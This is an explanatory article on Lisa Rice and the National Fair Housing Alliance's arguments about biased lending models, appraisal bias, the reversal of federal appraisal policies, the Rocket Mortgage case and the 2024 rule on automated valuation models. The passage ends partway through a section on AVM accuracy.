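# Lisa Rice on automated valuation models, appraisal bias and algorithmic insurance pricing

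## Lisa Rice, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the law on biased models

Lisa Rice is president and chief executive of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organization that works against discrimination in housing and lending. Much of her recent work concerns the computer models that companies use to make decisions about homes and their residents. A mortgage lender may estimate a home's value with a program called an automated valuation model (AVM) instead of relying on an appraisal, a licensed person's written opinion of the value. An insurer may use a score to decide whom to cover and what to charge. Rice argues that such models can carry past racial discrimination into present decisions, and that civil rights law already gives people a way to challenge them. Critics dispute parts of that argument, and in 2026 federal agencies moved to cut back some of the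 law it relies on.

Rice has run NFHA since the spring of 2018, when she succeeded Shanna Smith, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Lisa Rice Named Chief at NFHA* (2018). In a statement of October 14, 2026, NFHA (2026) still listed her as president and CEO. She told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in May 2023 that she had started under Smith at 15, as an intern at the Toledo Fair Housing Center in Ohio. The center was bringing many cases over redlining, the practice of refusing or limiting service to a neighborhood because of who lives there. Her parents had grown up in the segregated South and left Alabama and Arkansas partly because they could not vote there.

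On the podcast, Rice concluded from that history that the civil rights laws mostly help with single transactions. A Black woman can sue the bank that turns her down, for example, but the laws did not undo residential segregation or the habit of treating race as a sign of financial risk. This conclusion explains much of her interest in models. Rice later ran the Toledo center and, according to National Mortgage Professional, helped draft the part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law that created a fair lending office inside the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). NFHA is now suing the CFPB.

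NFHA, founded in 1988, is the trade association for more than 170 local and regional groups that investigate complaints and bring cases. Private groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). NFHA warns against reading the drop as a fall in discrimination, because funding cuts forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services.

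NFHA was challenging companies' models long before it had an AI team. In *Artificial Intelligence and Housing*, her January testimony to a Senate housing subcommittee, Rice (2024) traced this work to early settlements with Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate over insurance scoring and similar systems. NFHA turned toward AI with a case against Facebook. In *AI Innovation Explored*, her July testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, Rice (2024) said Facebook's advertising platform let advertisers exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian-American audiences but not white ones. Facebook agreed in a 2019 settlement to change the platform. Rice testified that during the litigation NFHA concluded it needed its own technical staff, and it set up a team of researchers and engineers under the data scientist Michael Akinwumi. The team is now called the Responsible AI Lab, and NFHA lists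 Akinwumi as its chief AI officer.

### How old discrimination gets into new models

Rice makes much the same argument about every system she discusses. The argument begins in the 1930s with the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced failing mortgages and graded neighborhoods from A (best) to D (hazardous, colored red on its maps). The agency's survey form had a field for Black residents. Rice told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast that she had not read every survey, but in all those she had read, any area with Black residents got the lowest grade, even if they made up 2% of the population. In her account, this made the housing market treat race as a measure of risk, and property values followed the grades.

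Models learn from the records of such decisions. Credit scoring is the clearest case in the January testimony. Mainstream banks cluster in white neighborhoods, so borrowers of color turn more often to payday and subprime lenders. Many of those lenders never report on-time payments to the credit bureaus, so the borrowers' files lack evidence that they are reliable. Lenders also steered people of color into subprime loans with abusive terms, more of those borrowers then faced debt collection, and the collections went on file. A model trained on these files will treat the results of this mistreatment as facts about the borrower.

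The model's decisions then affect the data used to develop later models, because a refusal or a higher interest rate influences what the borrower can do next. The Center for American Progress quotes Rice's statement to a Senate AI forum that the old systems keep generating "tainted, bias-laden data that serve as the building blocks" for automated ones.

How strongly this works in any particular model is an empirical question. Rice cites a 2019 study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that lenders overcharged Black and Latino mortgage borrowers by $765 million a year. Lenders that set prices by algorithm also discriminated, but about 40% less than lenders who dealt with borrowers face to face.

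Rice has a further point about accuracy, which seems to me the more interesting one for model builders to answer.

Credit scores look highly predictive when analysts test them on loans held by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Rice told the podcast that the same scores predict much less well for people outside the financial mainstream. If she is right, a lender that gets good results on existing borrowers learns little about the applicants it has been turning away.

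### What counts as AI, and what it might be good for

In both 2024 testimonies Rice gave NFHA's definition of AI: a computerized mechanism that can do at least one of the following.

- Discern patterns in data.
- Carry out exploratory, predictive, prescriptive or diagnostic analysis from data, logical reasoning or set rules.
- Generate patterns from data, logic or rules.

Rice's definition of AI is deliberately broad. She told Congress that NFHA wanted to make sure nobody overlooked the automated systems already used in housing and lending. Her first example is a rule-based credit scoring program that Fair, Isaac and Company built in 1958, two years after the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. A regression with 30 variables also counts. But the definition covers tools that have little in common technically, so evidence about one may not apply to another. This hardly matters for the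 legal argument, because a biased lending decision can break the law whatever software produced it.

Rice says the dangers of AI include entrenched bias, misinformation and the exclusion of people from services they need. But on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast she also called the technology "probably the best opportunity we have for creating more equitable systems", and said NFHA could not reach its goals for Black and Latino homeownership with existing models. Rice told the Senate subcommittee that AI could help lenders assess people with thin credit files by using rent payments and cash flow. It could also scan housing advertisements for discriminatory language, or search zoning codes for provisions that block affordable homes.

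For the law, the most important use of AI is to search for fairer models. Rice recalled that in NFHA's old case against Prudential, NFHA's side tested the variables and adjusted their weights by hand until it had a less discriminatory version. AI can now run that search and also look for variables that stand in for race or sex.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Rice's January testimony relies on two federal statutes. The Fair Housing Act, in her summary, prohibits any entity from discriminating in housing and mortgage lending because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability or familial status (roughly, having children). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits creditors from discriminating because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or certain sources of income. A mortgage lender therefore has to obey both acts, while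 a landlord who screens tenants with software has to obey the Fair Housing Act. Rice told the senators that buying a model from a vendor does not protect either of them from liability.

A person can prove discrimination under these acts in two ways. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Lawyers often call it intentional discrimination, but the term is misleading because the law does not require prejudice or any wish to harm. Rice's example is a model that uses race as a variable.

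Disparate impact concerns a policy that is neutral on its face. The claim has these steps:

1. The policy disproportionately harms members of a protected group.
2. The policy does not advance a legitimate interest, in which case the claim succeeds.
3. If it does advance one, the claim can still succeed if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest.

Suppose a lender's model has no race variable and approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. That gap meets the first step, but Rice said that "disparities alone are not sufficient" for liability. If the model predicts default, the lender has a legitimate reason to use it. A challenger would then need to identify another model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap, such as approval rates of 70% and 62%. Rice's own example of a policy that fails before that step is a mortgage model that counts arrest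 records, which she said do not predict default.

A fairer model may be slightly less accurate, and it is hard to say how much lost accuracy a court should ignore. Rice assured the senators that companies need not sacrifice legitimate business needs, but that assurance doesn't settle the question. The question is more pressing now that computing is cheap enough for a lender to compare many candidate models before choosing one.

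The two doctrines are also in some tension. Rice told the podcast that developers could build fairer models by using race or sex as an input, "if we are allowed". The law may not allow it. Rice gave the Senate a race variable as an example of potential disparate treatment, and a good motive is no obvious defense under a rule that ignores motive.

Her 2024 account of disparate impact now needs updating. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had recognized the doctrine since the 1970s. National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026) dates the CFPB's amendment to April 22, 2026. HousingWire's *National Fair Housing Alliance* page reported on May 28 that fair housing groups had sued to block the changes, which end disparate impact under the regulation. NFHA's amended complaint is dated August 11.

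Disparate impact claims are more secure under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*, that the act allows them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has proposed to remove its own rule on how to apply the doctrine, but it cannot overturn that decision. The National Association of Realtors, an industry group, sided with NFHA in comments filed in February, telling HUD that disparate impact liability was settled law (NAR, 2026). States can also act on their own. In guidance of September 17, which NFHA (2026) welcomed, fourteen state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

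### Auditing a model

In *Purpose, Process, and Monitoring*, Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022) proposed a way to examine a model from the first idea to daily use, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after the harm. Their framework covers credit and insurance scoring, underwriting, pricing, digital advertising and tenant screening. It draws on the model risk guidance that US bank regulators issued in 2011, and adds fairness to the risks an auditor should look for.

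At the Purpose stage, the auditor examines the business problem before the mathematics, asking whose interests the project serves and whether the algorithm is minimizing defaults or maximizing interest or profit. The auditor also checks how well the data represent protected groups, which fairness measures the company plans to use and where it will set any cutoff score. The auditor may conclude that the system should not be built.

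The Process stage covers the construction of the model:

- **Staff:** whether the team is diverse and trained to spot discriminatory effects.
- **Data:** where the data came from, and whether they are accurate, representative and fair.
- **Model:** the training method, any fairness constraints, and whether developers searched for less discriminatory alternatives.
- **Outcomes:** whether the finished model meets its goals, including low risk to consumers.
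- **Limits:** the known weaknesses, and the uses for which the model is unsuitable.

Monitoring begins once the model is making real decisions. The auditor compares live data with the development data, including which fields are missing and how the fairness measures have changed. This helps the company decide whether to retrain, patch or retire the model. The auditor also reviews the model's defenses against attacks that could expose personal records or corrupt results.

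The search for alternatives links the audit to the law because a company that documents its search will know whether it is exposed at the third step of a disparate impact claim. But almost everything on the list is internal to the company, so an outside group can't do this audit unless the company cooperates or the law compels it to.

### What NFHA asks for now

NFHA's current requests repeatedly address that problem of access. The policy recommendations in the 2026 NFHA Trends Report include civil rights protection in housing-related AI. A separate set of principles, dated July 13 (NFHA, 2026), is more detailed. These are the organization's positions, not Rice's personal testimony, although they follow hers closely in places.

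NFHA wants AI systems, from design through later updates, to comply with civil rights and consumer protection law, including the prohibitions on disparate impact and on variables that act as proxies for race. It wants the law to hold developers and vendors responsible, as well as the companies that deploy a model. It also wants accessible records of how developers trained and built each system. NFHA says regulators should be able to review systems before deployment, and enforcement bodies should have clear rights to see internal information, including third-party audits. It also says consumers should be able to refuse automated processing and get a human alternative without paying more or receiving worse service. In an August comment to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, NFHA (2026) also backed a right to an explanation of automated decisions, a right Rice had urged the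 Senate to support in 2024.

Some of the principles go well beyond housing models. NFHA wants limits on the use of consumer data, antitrust scrutiny of AI acquisitions, and negotiated benefits for communities before developers build AI infrastructure there. Its most demanding proposal may be independent safety audits of all AI models before deployment, not only the most advanced ones. Under the definition Rice gave Congress, that would include a small lender's regression-based scorecard. The principles include no lighter audit for simple models and no plan for who would pay for audits.

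## Appraisal bias: the evidence, the proposed remedies and their reversal

Lenders usually want an appraisal before they make or refinance a mortgage, and a low appraisal can lead to worse terms or no loan. Rice and NFHA argue that appraisers undervalue homes in Black and Latino neighborhoods, and that some undervalue a home because of who owns it. Between 2021 and 2024, federal agencies acted on parts of that argument. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed much of what they had done.

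### How an appraiser reaches a value

Government lawyers set out the usual method in the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2024) against Rocket Mortgage (more on that case below). The appraiser takes these steps:

1. Inspect the home and gather details from tax records and property databases.
2. Find recent sales of similar homes nearby, known as comparables or comps, often choosing some that are better than the home and some that are worse.
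3. Adjust each comp's sale price for its differences from the home.
4. Settle on a value in light of the adjusted prices.

Suppose a comparable home sold for $500,000. It has a garage that the appraised home lacks, which the appraiser values at $20,000, and one fewer bathroom, valued at $15,000. The adjusted price is $500,000 − $20,000 + $15,000, or $495,000.

Bias can affect the choice of comps, the size of the adjustments and where the appraiser draws the neighborhood's boundary. The boundary matters because the standard form asks for the neighborhood's price range. An appraiser can usually give a reason for each choice, so a single report rarely proves bias. Older appraisal standards explicitly told appraisers to consider a neighborhood's racial makeup, until the Justice Department sued in the 1970s to end the practice.

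The feedback Rice describes in credit models can also occur in appraisals, even if no appraiser is prejudiced. If redlining pushed down prices in a neighborhood, low sale prices there lead to low appraisals, which influence the next sale prices, which appraisers then use as comparables.

### What the studies measure

People use the phrase "appraisal bias" for at least three different claims:

- Homes in Black neighborhoods sell for less than similar homes in white neighborhoods.
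- Appraisers value homes in Black neighborhoods below the price that a buyer has agreed to pay.
- An appraiser gives a home a lower value because the owner is Black.

Depressed neighborhood prices and biased appraisals can occur separately. Appraisals can be accurate in a neighborhood where prices are depressed, and an appraiser can undervalue a Black owner's home on a mostly white street.

Rice told Congress in July 2024 that in 2021 appraisers valued homes in white neighborhoods "nearly 250% higher" than comparable homes in similar Black neighborhoods. The gap for Latino neighborhoods was almost 278%, she said. Her source was a 2022 report by the sociologists Junia Howell and Elizabeth Korver-Glenn, who controlled for house quality, neighborhood socioeconomic status and local amenities, according to the Justice Department. She also cited an estimate by Jonathan Rothwell and Andre Perry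 of the Brookings Institution that homes in predominantly Black communities were undervalued by 43% on average, a loss of $162 billion in equity.

The two percentages can't both describe the same gap. If homes in white neighborhoods are worth 250% more, a $200,000 home in a Black neighborhood would be worth $700,000 in a white one. If homes in Black neighborhoods are undervalued by 43%, the same home would be worth about $350,000. Different comparison groups or statistical controls might account for some of the discrepancy, but anyone quoting both figures should explain it.

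The 43% from Brookings is probably a gap before controlling for the features of the home and the area, and the $162 billion in Rice's testimony is probably a loss after those controls. In an earlier Brookings study, *The Devaluation of Assets in Black Neighborhoods* (2018), Perry, Rothwell and David Harshbarger found that homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were worth 23% less after such controls, a total loss of $156 billion. The $162 billion is close to that total, but 43% is nearly twice the earlier percentage. If the two figures do differ in this way, the smaller percentage belongs beside the dollar figure.

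Neither pair of numbers shows that appraisers made mistakes. When someone buys a home, the appraised value is usually close to the sale price, so average appraised values mostly follow the market. Rice calls homes "undervalued" by comparing them with what they might fetch in a white neighborhood. That is a reasonable way to estimate what segregation costs Black homeowners, but an appraiser's job is to estimate what a home would sell for in its actual neighborhood.

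Critics say that even the price gap has little to do with race. In July 2025, HUD (2025) cited data from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank, when explaining why it had withdrawn several appraisal policies. It said that education, average credit scores and family formation were more likely to be significant drivers of the differences. Tobias Peter and Ed Pinto, who direct AEI's housing center, said their research had found similar disparities in white communities of similar socioeconomic status, "thereby invalidating the argument that the disparities were race based."

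This is a serious objection. If poorer white areas show the same gaps, a researcher who compares Black and white neighborhoods without careful controls may be measuring class rather than race. But "invalidating" is too strong, because the AEI comparison suggests only that socioeconomic status matters, and race could still matter once status is held constant. Howell and Korver-Glenn controlled for status and still found a large gap, so much of the dispute is about which controls to use.

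Rice's argument that credit scores reflect past discrimination could serve as a reply to AEI, although she made it about lending models and not in response to AEI. If she is right, controlling for credit scores would remove part of the effect of discrimination along with the effect of credit risk. That makes sense when studying whether today's appraisers treat neighborhoods differently, but much less sense when measuring the effects of past discrimination.

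Comparing appraisals with contract prices comes closer to testing appraisers. Freddie Mac researchers reported in *Racial and Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2021) that 12.5% of purchase appraisals in majority-Black neighborhoods came in below the contract price, compared with 7.4% in white neighborhoods. A low appraisal can force the buyer to find more cash, renegotiate or abandon the purchase.

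The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has published data with a similar pattern. In an October op-ed, *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, Goldstein and Squires (2026) wrote that appraisals below the sale price were more common in minority communities, and appraisals above it were more common in white ones. They see no explanation for this pattern other than racial or ethnic bias.

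Another possible reason is that buyers in some markets bid further above recent sales than buyers elsewhere, so an appraiser who relies on those sales will appraise below the contract price. Sparse sales also make appraisals less accurate, although that alone should produce more errors in both directions. The AEI argument about education and credit scores doesn't carry over easily, because they can explain why buyers pay less in an area, and the contract price already reflects that. Goldstein and Squires describe no controls for any of these factors.

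They also credit federal attention for a sharp drop in both kinds of gap that began around 2020–2021. But the federal task force on appraisals was created only in June 2021 and published its plan in 2022, so most of its work came too late to explain the start of the drop. Publicity and the unusual housing market of the pandemic may each have changed appraisers' behavior before then.

Much of the public evidence for the claim that appraisers treat individual owners differently consists of individual cases. Rice told Congress about homeowners of color who "whitewashed" their homes, removing every sign of their race to get a fair value. A higher second appraisal suggests bias because the house is the same. But two honest appraisals of one house can differ, and reporters have little reason to cover the ones that match. Such cases can therefore show that bias happens, but not how often.

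### NFHA's review of the profession's rules

NFHA's most detailed work on appraisals began as a government commission. On May 14, 2021, the Appraisal Subcommittee, a federal body that oversees the regulation of appraisers, approved a review of the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) and the criteria for becoming an appraiser, according to NFHA (2022). The Appraisal Foundation, a private organization, issues both. The subcommittee paid for the review and an association of licensing bodies managed it, as CLEAR's *Report Released on Review of USPAP and AQB Criteria* explains. NFHA carried it out with two law firms. The organizers called the review independent, and it was independent of the Foundation, but NFHA was already an advocate on the subject.

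The reviewers asked whether the rules encouraged bias, and published their findings in January 2022. NFHA's presentation of the results, *Identifying Bias and Barriers, Promoting Equity* (2022), divides the analysis and recommendations into governance, fair housing requirements and training, barriers to entry, data, and enforcement. According to Jensen (2022), in *Scathing Report Critiques The Appraisal Industry's Governance Issue*, the reviewers objected that training gave appraisers no specific guidance or examples of what the law prohibits. They wanted the 15-hour introductory course to include comprehensive fair housing training.

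They also criticized the requirements for college degrees and up to 3,000 hours of supervised experience. Finding a supervisor is often harder than working the hours, because the supervisor gives up time and money to train a future competitor. In an NFHA release (2022), Rice said the problems affected "every homeowner in the U.S." and called on regulators, Congress and the industry to act.

A year later, NFHA and allied groups made demands based on the findings in NFHA's *Advocate Comments regarding Appraisal Bias* (2023). They objected that industry sponsors paid the Foundation for the right to appoint trustees, who chose the people who wrote the rules. The Foundation also charged appraisers and the public for access to the standards. The profession was 97% white and 70% male, and the groups wanted each entry requirement tested for disparate impact. They asked the subcommittee to hold public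 hearings and set deadlines for reform.

The complaints about governance seem strong, since few people would defend putting a licensed profession's rules behind a paywall, but their connection to undervalued homes is indirect. NFHA's proposal to limit appraisers' discretion in the comparable-sales method would address undervaluation more directly, though a strict rule about comps could produce bad values for unusual homes. Rules also need enforcement. In the Rocket case, the company that assigned the appraiser had already told him to look for comps within a mile and to explain large adjustments.

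In September 2022 NFHA and its allies commented on a proposal to add nondiscrimination language to the USPAP ethics rule (NFHA's *USPAP Third Exposure Draft* (2022)), and the Appraisal Foundation's new language took effect in January 2024. HUD made a conciliation agreement with the Foundation under President Biden. Goldstein and Squires list this agreement among the settlements that HUD has since canceled.

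### The federal task force and the second look

President Biden created the Interagency Task Force on Property Appraisal and Valuation Equity, or PAVE, in June 2021. HUD led the group of 13 agencies. In its 2022 action plan, the task force promised stronger "guardrails against unlawful discrimination in all stages of residential valuation," as quoted by Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog.

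One result was a clearer procedure for reconsideration of value. A borrower who thinks an appraisal is wrong can ask the lender to have the appraiser review it, for instance by citing comparable sales the appraiser missed or a factual error. In 2024 the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the part of HUD that insures mortgages, wrote such a process into its rules. HUD said the process would give borrowers "greater ability to have their home valuation reconsidered". It seems useful whether or not race is involved, since a borrower can point to a missing sale without proving what the appraiser was thinking.

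The FHA policy was due to cover loans with case numbers assigned from September 2, 2024, but HUD postponed the start. HUD rescinded the policy on March 19, 2025, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD and OMB Announce Termination of Policies Introduced Under PAVE Task Force*. The policy was in force for less than seven months, too short to learn much about whether it worked. HUD also withdrew a 2021 policy on fair housing compliance in appraisals.

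HUD used the July 10 announcement mostly to give its reasons, and effectively disbanded PAVE at the same time. HUD Secretary Scott Turner said the policies had burdened professionals with red tape that "drove up costs" and discouraged people from taking part in the market. HUD gave no estimate of those costs. Other critics had argued that PAVE concentrated on appraisers and neglected the underlying causes of the valuation gaps. That criticism is fair for the price gap in particular, because no procedure for correcting appraisals will do much about low sale prices in a neighborhood.

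HUD said it would continue to enforce the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a borrower can still bring a discrimination claim. But FHA no longer requires lenders to follow the 2024 procedure, which might have corrected an appraisal before anyone went to court.

NFHA (2025) responded in November 2025 by arguing that the administration's housing policies were hurting renters and homeowners and worsening a crisis of fair and affordable housing.

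### The case against Rocket Mortgage

The Justice Department's lawsuit is about the treatment of Francesca Cheroutes, a Black woman who owns a duplex in Hale, a Denver neighborhood that is about 77% white and 5% Black. In January 2021 she applied to Rocket to refinance the duplex. Rocket ordered an appraisal through Solidifi, a company that manages appraisers for lenders, and Solidifi assigned Maksym Mykhailyna. He met Cheroutes during the inspection and valued the duplex at $640,000.

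| Date | Value of the duplex |
| --- | --- |
| July 2013 | $552,000 |
| February 2015 | $575,000 |
| October 2016 | $600,000 |
| December 2018 | $755,000 |
| May 2020 | $860,000 |
| January 2021 (Mykhailyna) | $640,000 |
| March 2022 (no interior inspection) | $885,000 |

The Justice Department alleges bias at each point where an appraiser has discretion. Mykhailyna's search found six duplex sales within a mile. He used one of them and widened the search to 2.5 miles. He took four of his comparable sales from the five duplexes to the east, in areas with more Black residents, and none from the 22 to the west. Two of his comparable sales were next to a busy commercial street with a poor reputation, but he added only about 2% to their prices to account for it.

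He also cut the prices of two comparable properties by more than $90,000 each because their lots were larger, using a rate of $40 per square foot. In 12 of 16 other appraisals of small multi-unit buildings in Denver, he had used $5 or less. At $5, each cut would have been about $12,000.

Some of the government's arithmetic is less convincing. Five of the six duplexes that sold within a mile went for between $660,000 and $700,000, which, before any adjustments, is closer to Mykhailyna's figure than to the earlier $860,000. Cheroutes had spent about $200,000 on renovations after buying the duplex, which could justify a large adjustment, but that would need to be argued in court. The department also says that counting two basement bedrooms would have added $320,000, but an average price per bedroom is a poor guide to what one more basement bedroom is worth. Adding that amount would bring the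 value to $960,000, higher than any other valuation of the property.

The contrast with Mykhailyna's own earlier appraisal is harder to explain away. A month before, he had appraised a fourplex in the same neighborhood for white owners. That time he did use comps to the west, including two across the boulevard that he later called a hard boundary, and he added about 10% to the prices of comps in worse locations. This is only one comparison, and the buildings were of different kinds, but it holds the appraiser and the area fixed, which the national studies can't do.

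Mykhailyna denies that his appraisal was biased. In 2025 Colorado's appraisal board revoked his license and fined him $97,500, according to *Rocket and DOJ may be poised to settle appraisal bias suit* (Baynes, 2026). The board found that his company had unlicensed people outside the United States complete appraisals, then attached licensed appraisers' signatures. The finding damages his credibility, but it also makes carelessness a more plausible explanation for some of the errors.

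The claims against the companies depend on what they did with the appraisal. Cheroutes told Rocket that she believed the value was discriminatory. The government says Rocket gave her a choice between accepting the value and losing the application, then canceled the application when she kept objecting. Rocket says it twice offered her a reconsideration of value, which she declined. Rocket and Solidifi also argued that rules protecting appraisers' independence barred them from interfering.

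Judge Gordon Gallagher rejected that argument in an order of September 12, 2025, reported by Inman (2025), and refused to dismiss the claims against either company. He wrote that the independence rules allow appraisal management companies to ask an appraiser to consider more information or correct errors, and that Rocket hadn't explained why it didn't order a second appraisal. He also held that Solidifi could be liable for an independent contractor's discrimination. The order only lets the claims go forward, but if other courts follow it, a lender that ignores a credible complaint will have trouble using the appraiser's independence as a defense.

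Rocket had meanwhile sued HUD, arguing that the government held lenders responsible for appraisers' decisions while ordering them to stay out of those decisions. A federal judge dismissed that suit as moot in March 2026 because HUD had already rescinded the challenged policies. The case over Cheroutes's appraisal continued. In early August 2026 the parties told the court there was "a reasonable prospect of settlement for all or part of this case", and the Justice Department asked to pause the deadlines (Law360's *DOJ, Rocket Mortgage See 'Reasonable' Chance To Settle*). Neither side suggested that a deal was imminent (Martinez, 2026, *DOJ, Rocket ready to talk settlement in appraisal bias case*).

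### Appraisal data after PAVE

PAVE had recommended wider public access to appraisal data, and FHFA began to publish summary statistics from the Uniform Appraisal Dataset. Goldstein and Squires wrote that by October 2026 FHFA had released no annual data for any year after 2023. Researchers therefore can't use that series to check what happened to low appraisals after the 2025 reversal.

Congress reopened the question with the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on July 11, 2026. According to Goldstein and Squires, section 704 calls for a study of whether the government should collect appraisal data and share them with agencies, researchers, advocates and the public. The comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, has 240 days to finish it, or until early March 2027 if counted from enactment. The section provides only for a study, so any new release of data would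 need a further decision.

Neighborhood totals are enough to track how often appraisals fall below the sale price. To check whether an appraiser treats Black and white owners differently, a researcher needs that appraiser's comps and adjustments across many homes, along with the owners' race. The government assembled some of this data for one Denver appraiser during an investigation. Publishing it for the whole country would make claims like Rice's and AEI's much easier to test, but could expose individual borrowers' finances.

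## The 2024 federal rule on automated valuation models

Mortgage lenders and real estate websites rely on automated valuation models (AVMs), which Brookings (2023) ranks among the most established and impactful algorithmic systems in the United States. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), a rule issued by six federal agencies, requires mortgage companies to adopt quality controls for the AVMs they use, including controls against discrimination. NFHA got the discrimination provision it had asked for since 2022, but it lost most of its arguments about what the rule should cover and how specific it should be.

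### How an AVM values a home

The developer of an AVM starts with records of past sales, including each home's price, size, age and location. A statistical method estimates how those features relate to price, and the program applies the result to other homes. The method may be an ordinary regression or a more complex machine learning model. Here is a hypothetical AVM, much simpler than any a lender would use:

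value = $50,000 + ($150 × square feet) + neighborhood adjustment

Suppose homes in neighborhood A have sold for $60,000 more than their size would predict, and homes in neighborhood B for $60,000 less. The model would then value a 1,500-square-foot home at $335,000 in A and $215,000 in B. The formula has no race variable, but if B is mostly Black and redlining helped push down its prices, every new estimate there will be lower as a result.

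The first of two objections Rice put to Congress in July 2024 was that an AVM depends on comparable sales, and its estimates become data for later transactions. She accepted that an AVM may be faster, cheaper, more consistent and less prone to bias than a person. For example, it cannot react to family photos on the wall.

Rice is right about the mechanism but, as with appraisals, a low value can be accurate. If the home in B would sell for only $215,000, an estimate of $335,000 would let the owner borrow far more than a sale could repay. Better quality control therefore can't do much about this objection, because the problem is in the market prices the model is supposed to predict.

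Her second objection is that AVMs are less accurate in neighborhoods of color. They work best where homes are alike and sell often, as in many suburban subdivisions, which Rice said tend to be majority-white. Neighborhoods of color tend to have older and more varied homes. Their residents also stay longer, so the model has fewer sales to use.

### Appraisal waivers and the two-track problem

Uneven accuracy matters more when it decides who needs an appraisal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept some mortgages without one, in these steps:

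1. The lender submits the loan file with an estimated value, for a refinance, or the contract price, for a purchase.
2. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac runs the file through its own models, which may include an AVM, to decide whether that figure is acceptable.
3. If the figure and the rest of the loan fall within its risk limits, it offers to waive the appraisal.

Fannie Mae has called an appraisal waiver "value acceptance" since March 2023, partly to stop implying that an appraisal is the default. A borrower with a waiver avoids the appraiser's fee and the risk of a low appraisal.

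Rice warned of a "bifurcated valuation system" in which people of color more often have to pay for traditional appraisals, which tend to undervalue their homes. She presented this as a risk and gave no waiver rates by neighborhood to show that it had happened.

Fannie Mae generally considers a waiver only if it has an earlier appraisal of the home on file, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance and National Consumer Law Center's comment letter on the proposed rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2023). This requirement makes the risk plausible. If Rice is right that homeowners of color move less often, fewer of their homes may have a recent appraisal on file. An earlier appraisal that was too low could also affect the new decision.

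### What is known about AVM errors

The main research on AVM errors by neighborhood comes from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization. In *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) found larger errors in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones and attributed the difference to consistently lower sale prices.

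If an AVM misses by $20,000 on every home, its error is 5% on a $400,000 home and 10% on a $200,000 home. The higher percentage matters to the owner of the cheaper home, who may lose a tenth of its value as collateral instead of a twentieth, but it doesn't prove that the model performs badly in the cheaper neighborhood.

The size of an AVM's errors also doesn't show whether its valuations are too high or too low. An AVM that values half the homes 10% too high and the rest 10% too low has an average absolute error of 10% but no overall tendency to undervalue. Rice's argument about lost equity needs evidence that the errors in Black neighborhoods are mostly undervaluations.

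Neal and Zhu returned to the subject in two later papers, so the three papers are one line of research rather than independent confirmations. Zhu, Neal and Young (2022), in *Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, again framed the problem as higher error "as a percentage of value". Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, wrote that AVMs could reduce costs and improve accuracy, but that research had shown they could produce larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighborhoods.

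The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) ran its own test of automated valuation models (AVMs) at a three-day hackathon at American University in June 2023. Thirty people took part, according to UrbanGeekz's *NFHA Hosts Hackathon to Remove AI Bias in Housing & Lending Sectors* (2023). According to NFHA's *Winning Team Announced at NFHA’s Inaugural Tech Equity Hackathon* (2023), teams had to test an AVM for racial bias, measure any bias, find the features that drove it, describe the possible harms, and recommend policies that would reduce the bias without hurting the model's performance. Michael Akinwumi of NFHA said in Technical.ly's *Check out the winners of the National Fair Housing Alliance’s first Tech* (2023) that the winners were the only team to use several machine learning models to look for the cause of the bias.

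Rice told Congress that the teams had found disproportionate errors in communities of color. They also found that AVMs were slow to reflect rising values in gentrifying Black and Latino neighborhoods. In some cases, she said, AVMs "had only a 15% rate of accuracy in Black communities."

That number is not usable as it stands. Rice cited no source for it and did not define accuracy, and NFHA's announcement of the winners contains no error rates. AVM testers often count the share of estimates that fall within a set distance of the sale price. A model is terrible if only 15% of its estimates come within 10% of the price, but it may be quite ordinary if 15% come within 1%. Rice also gave no matching figure for white communities, and "in some cases" could mean a few neighborhoods or one team's model. The Urban Institute's work is better evidence for her point, though its finding is less dramatic.

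### Why NFHA thought four factors were too few

Congress had ordered the agencies to regulate AVMs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but they did not propose a rule until June 2023. Dodd-Frank added a section to an older banking law, the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989. According to the Federal Register, the new section requires quality controls for AVMs that are meant to:

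1. give users good reason to trust the estimates;
2. stop anyone from tampering with the data;
3. keep conflicts of interest out as far as possible;
4. check the model's work on randomly chosen samples;
5. deal with any other factor the agencies consider appropriate.

The last clause let the agencies add a nondiscrimination standard. NFHA, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, which represents low-income consumers) and other groups had urged them to do so in a letter of May 13, 2022, and also to read nondiscrimination into the existing four standards.

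In the August 2023 letter, NFHA and NCLC explained why the first four would not be enough. Their best argument is that good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group. Take a hypothetical AVM that values 10,000 homes:

| | Homes | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger group | 9,000 | 5% |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 15% |
| All homes | 10,000 | 6% |

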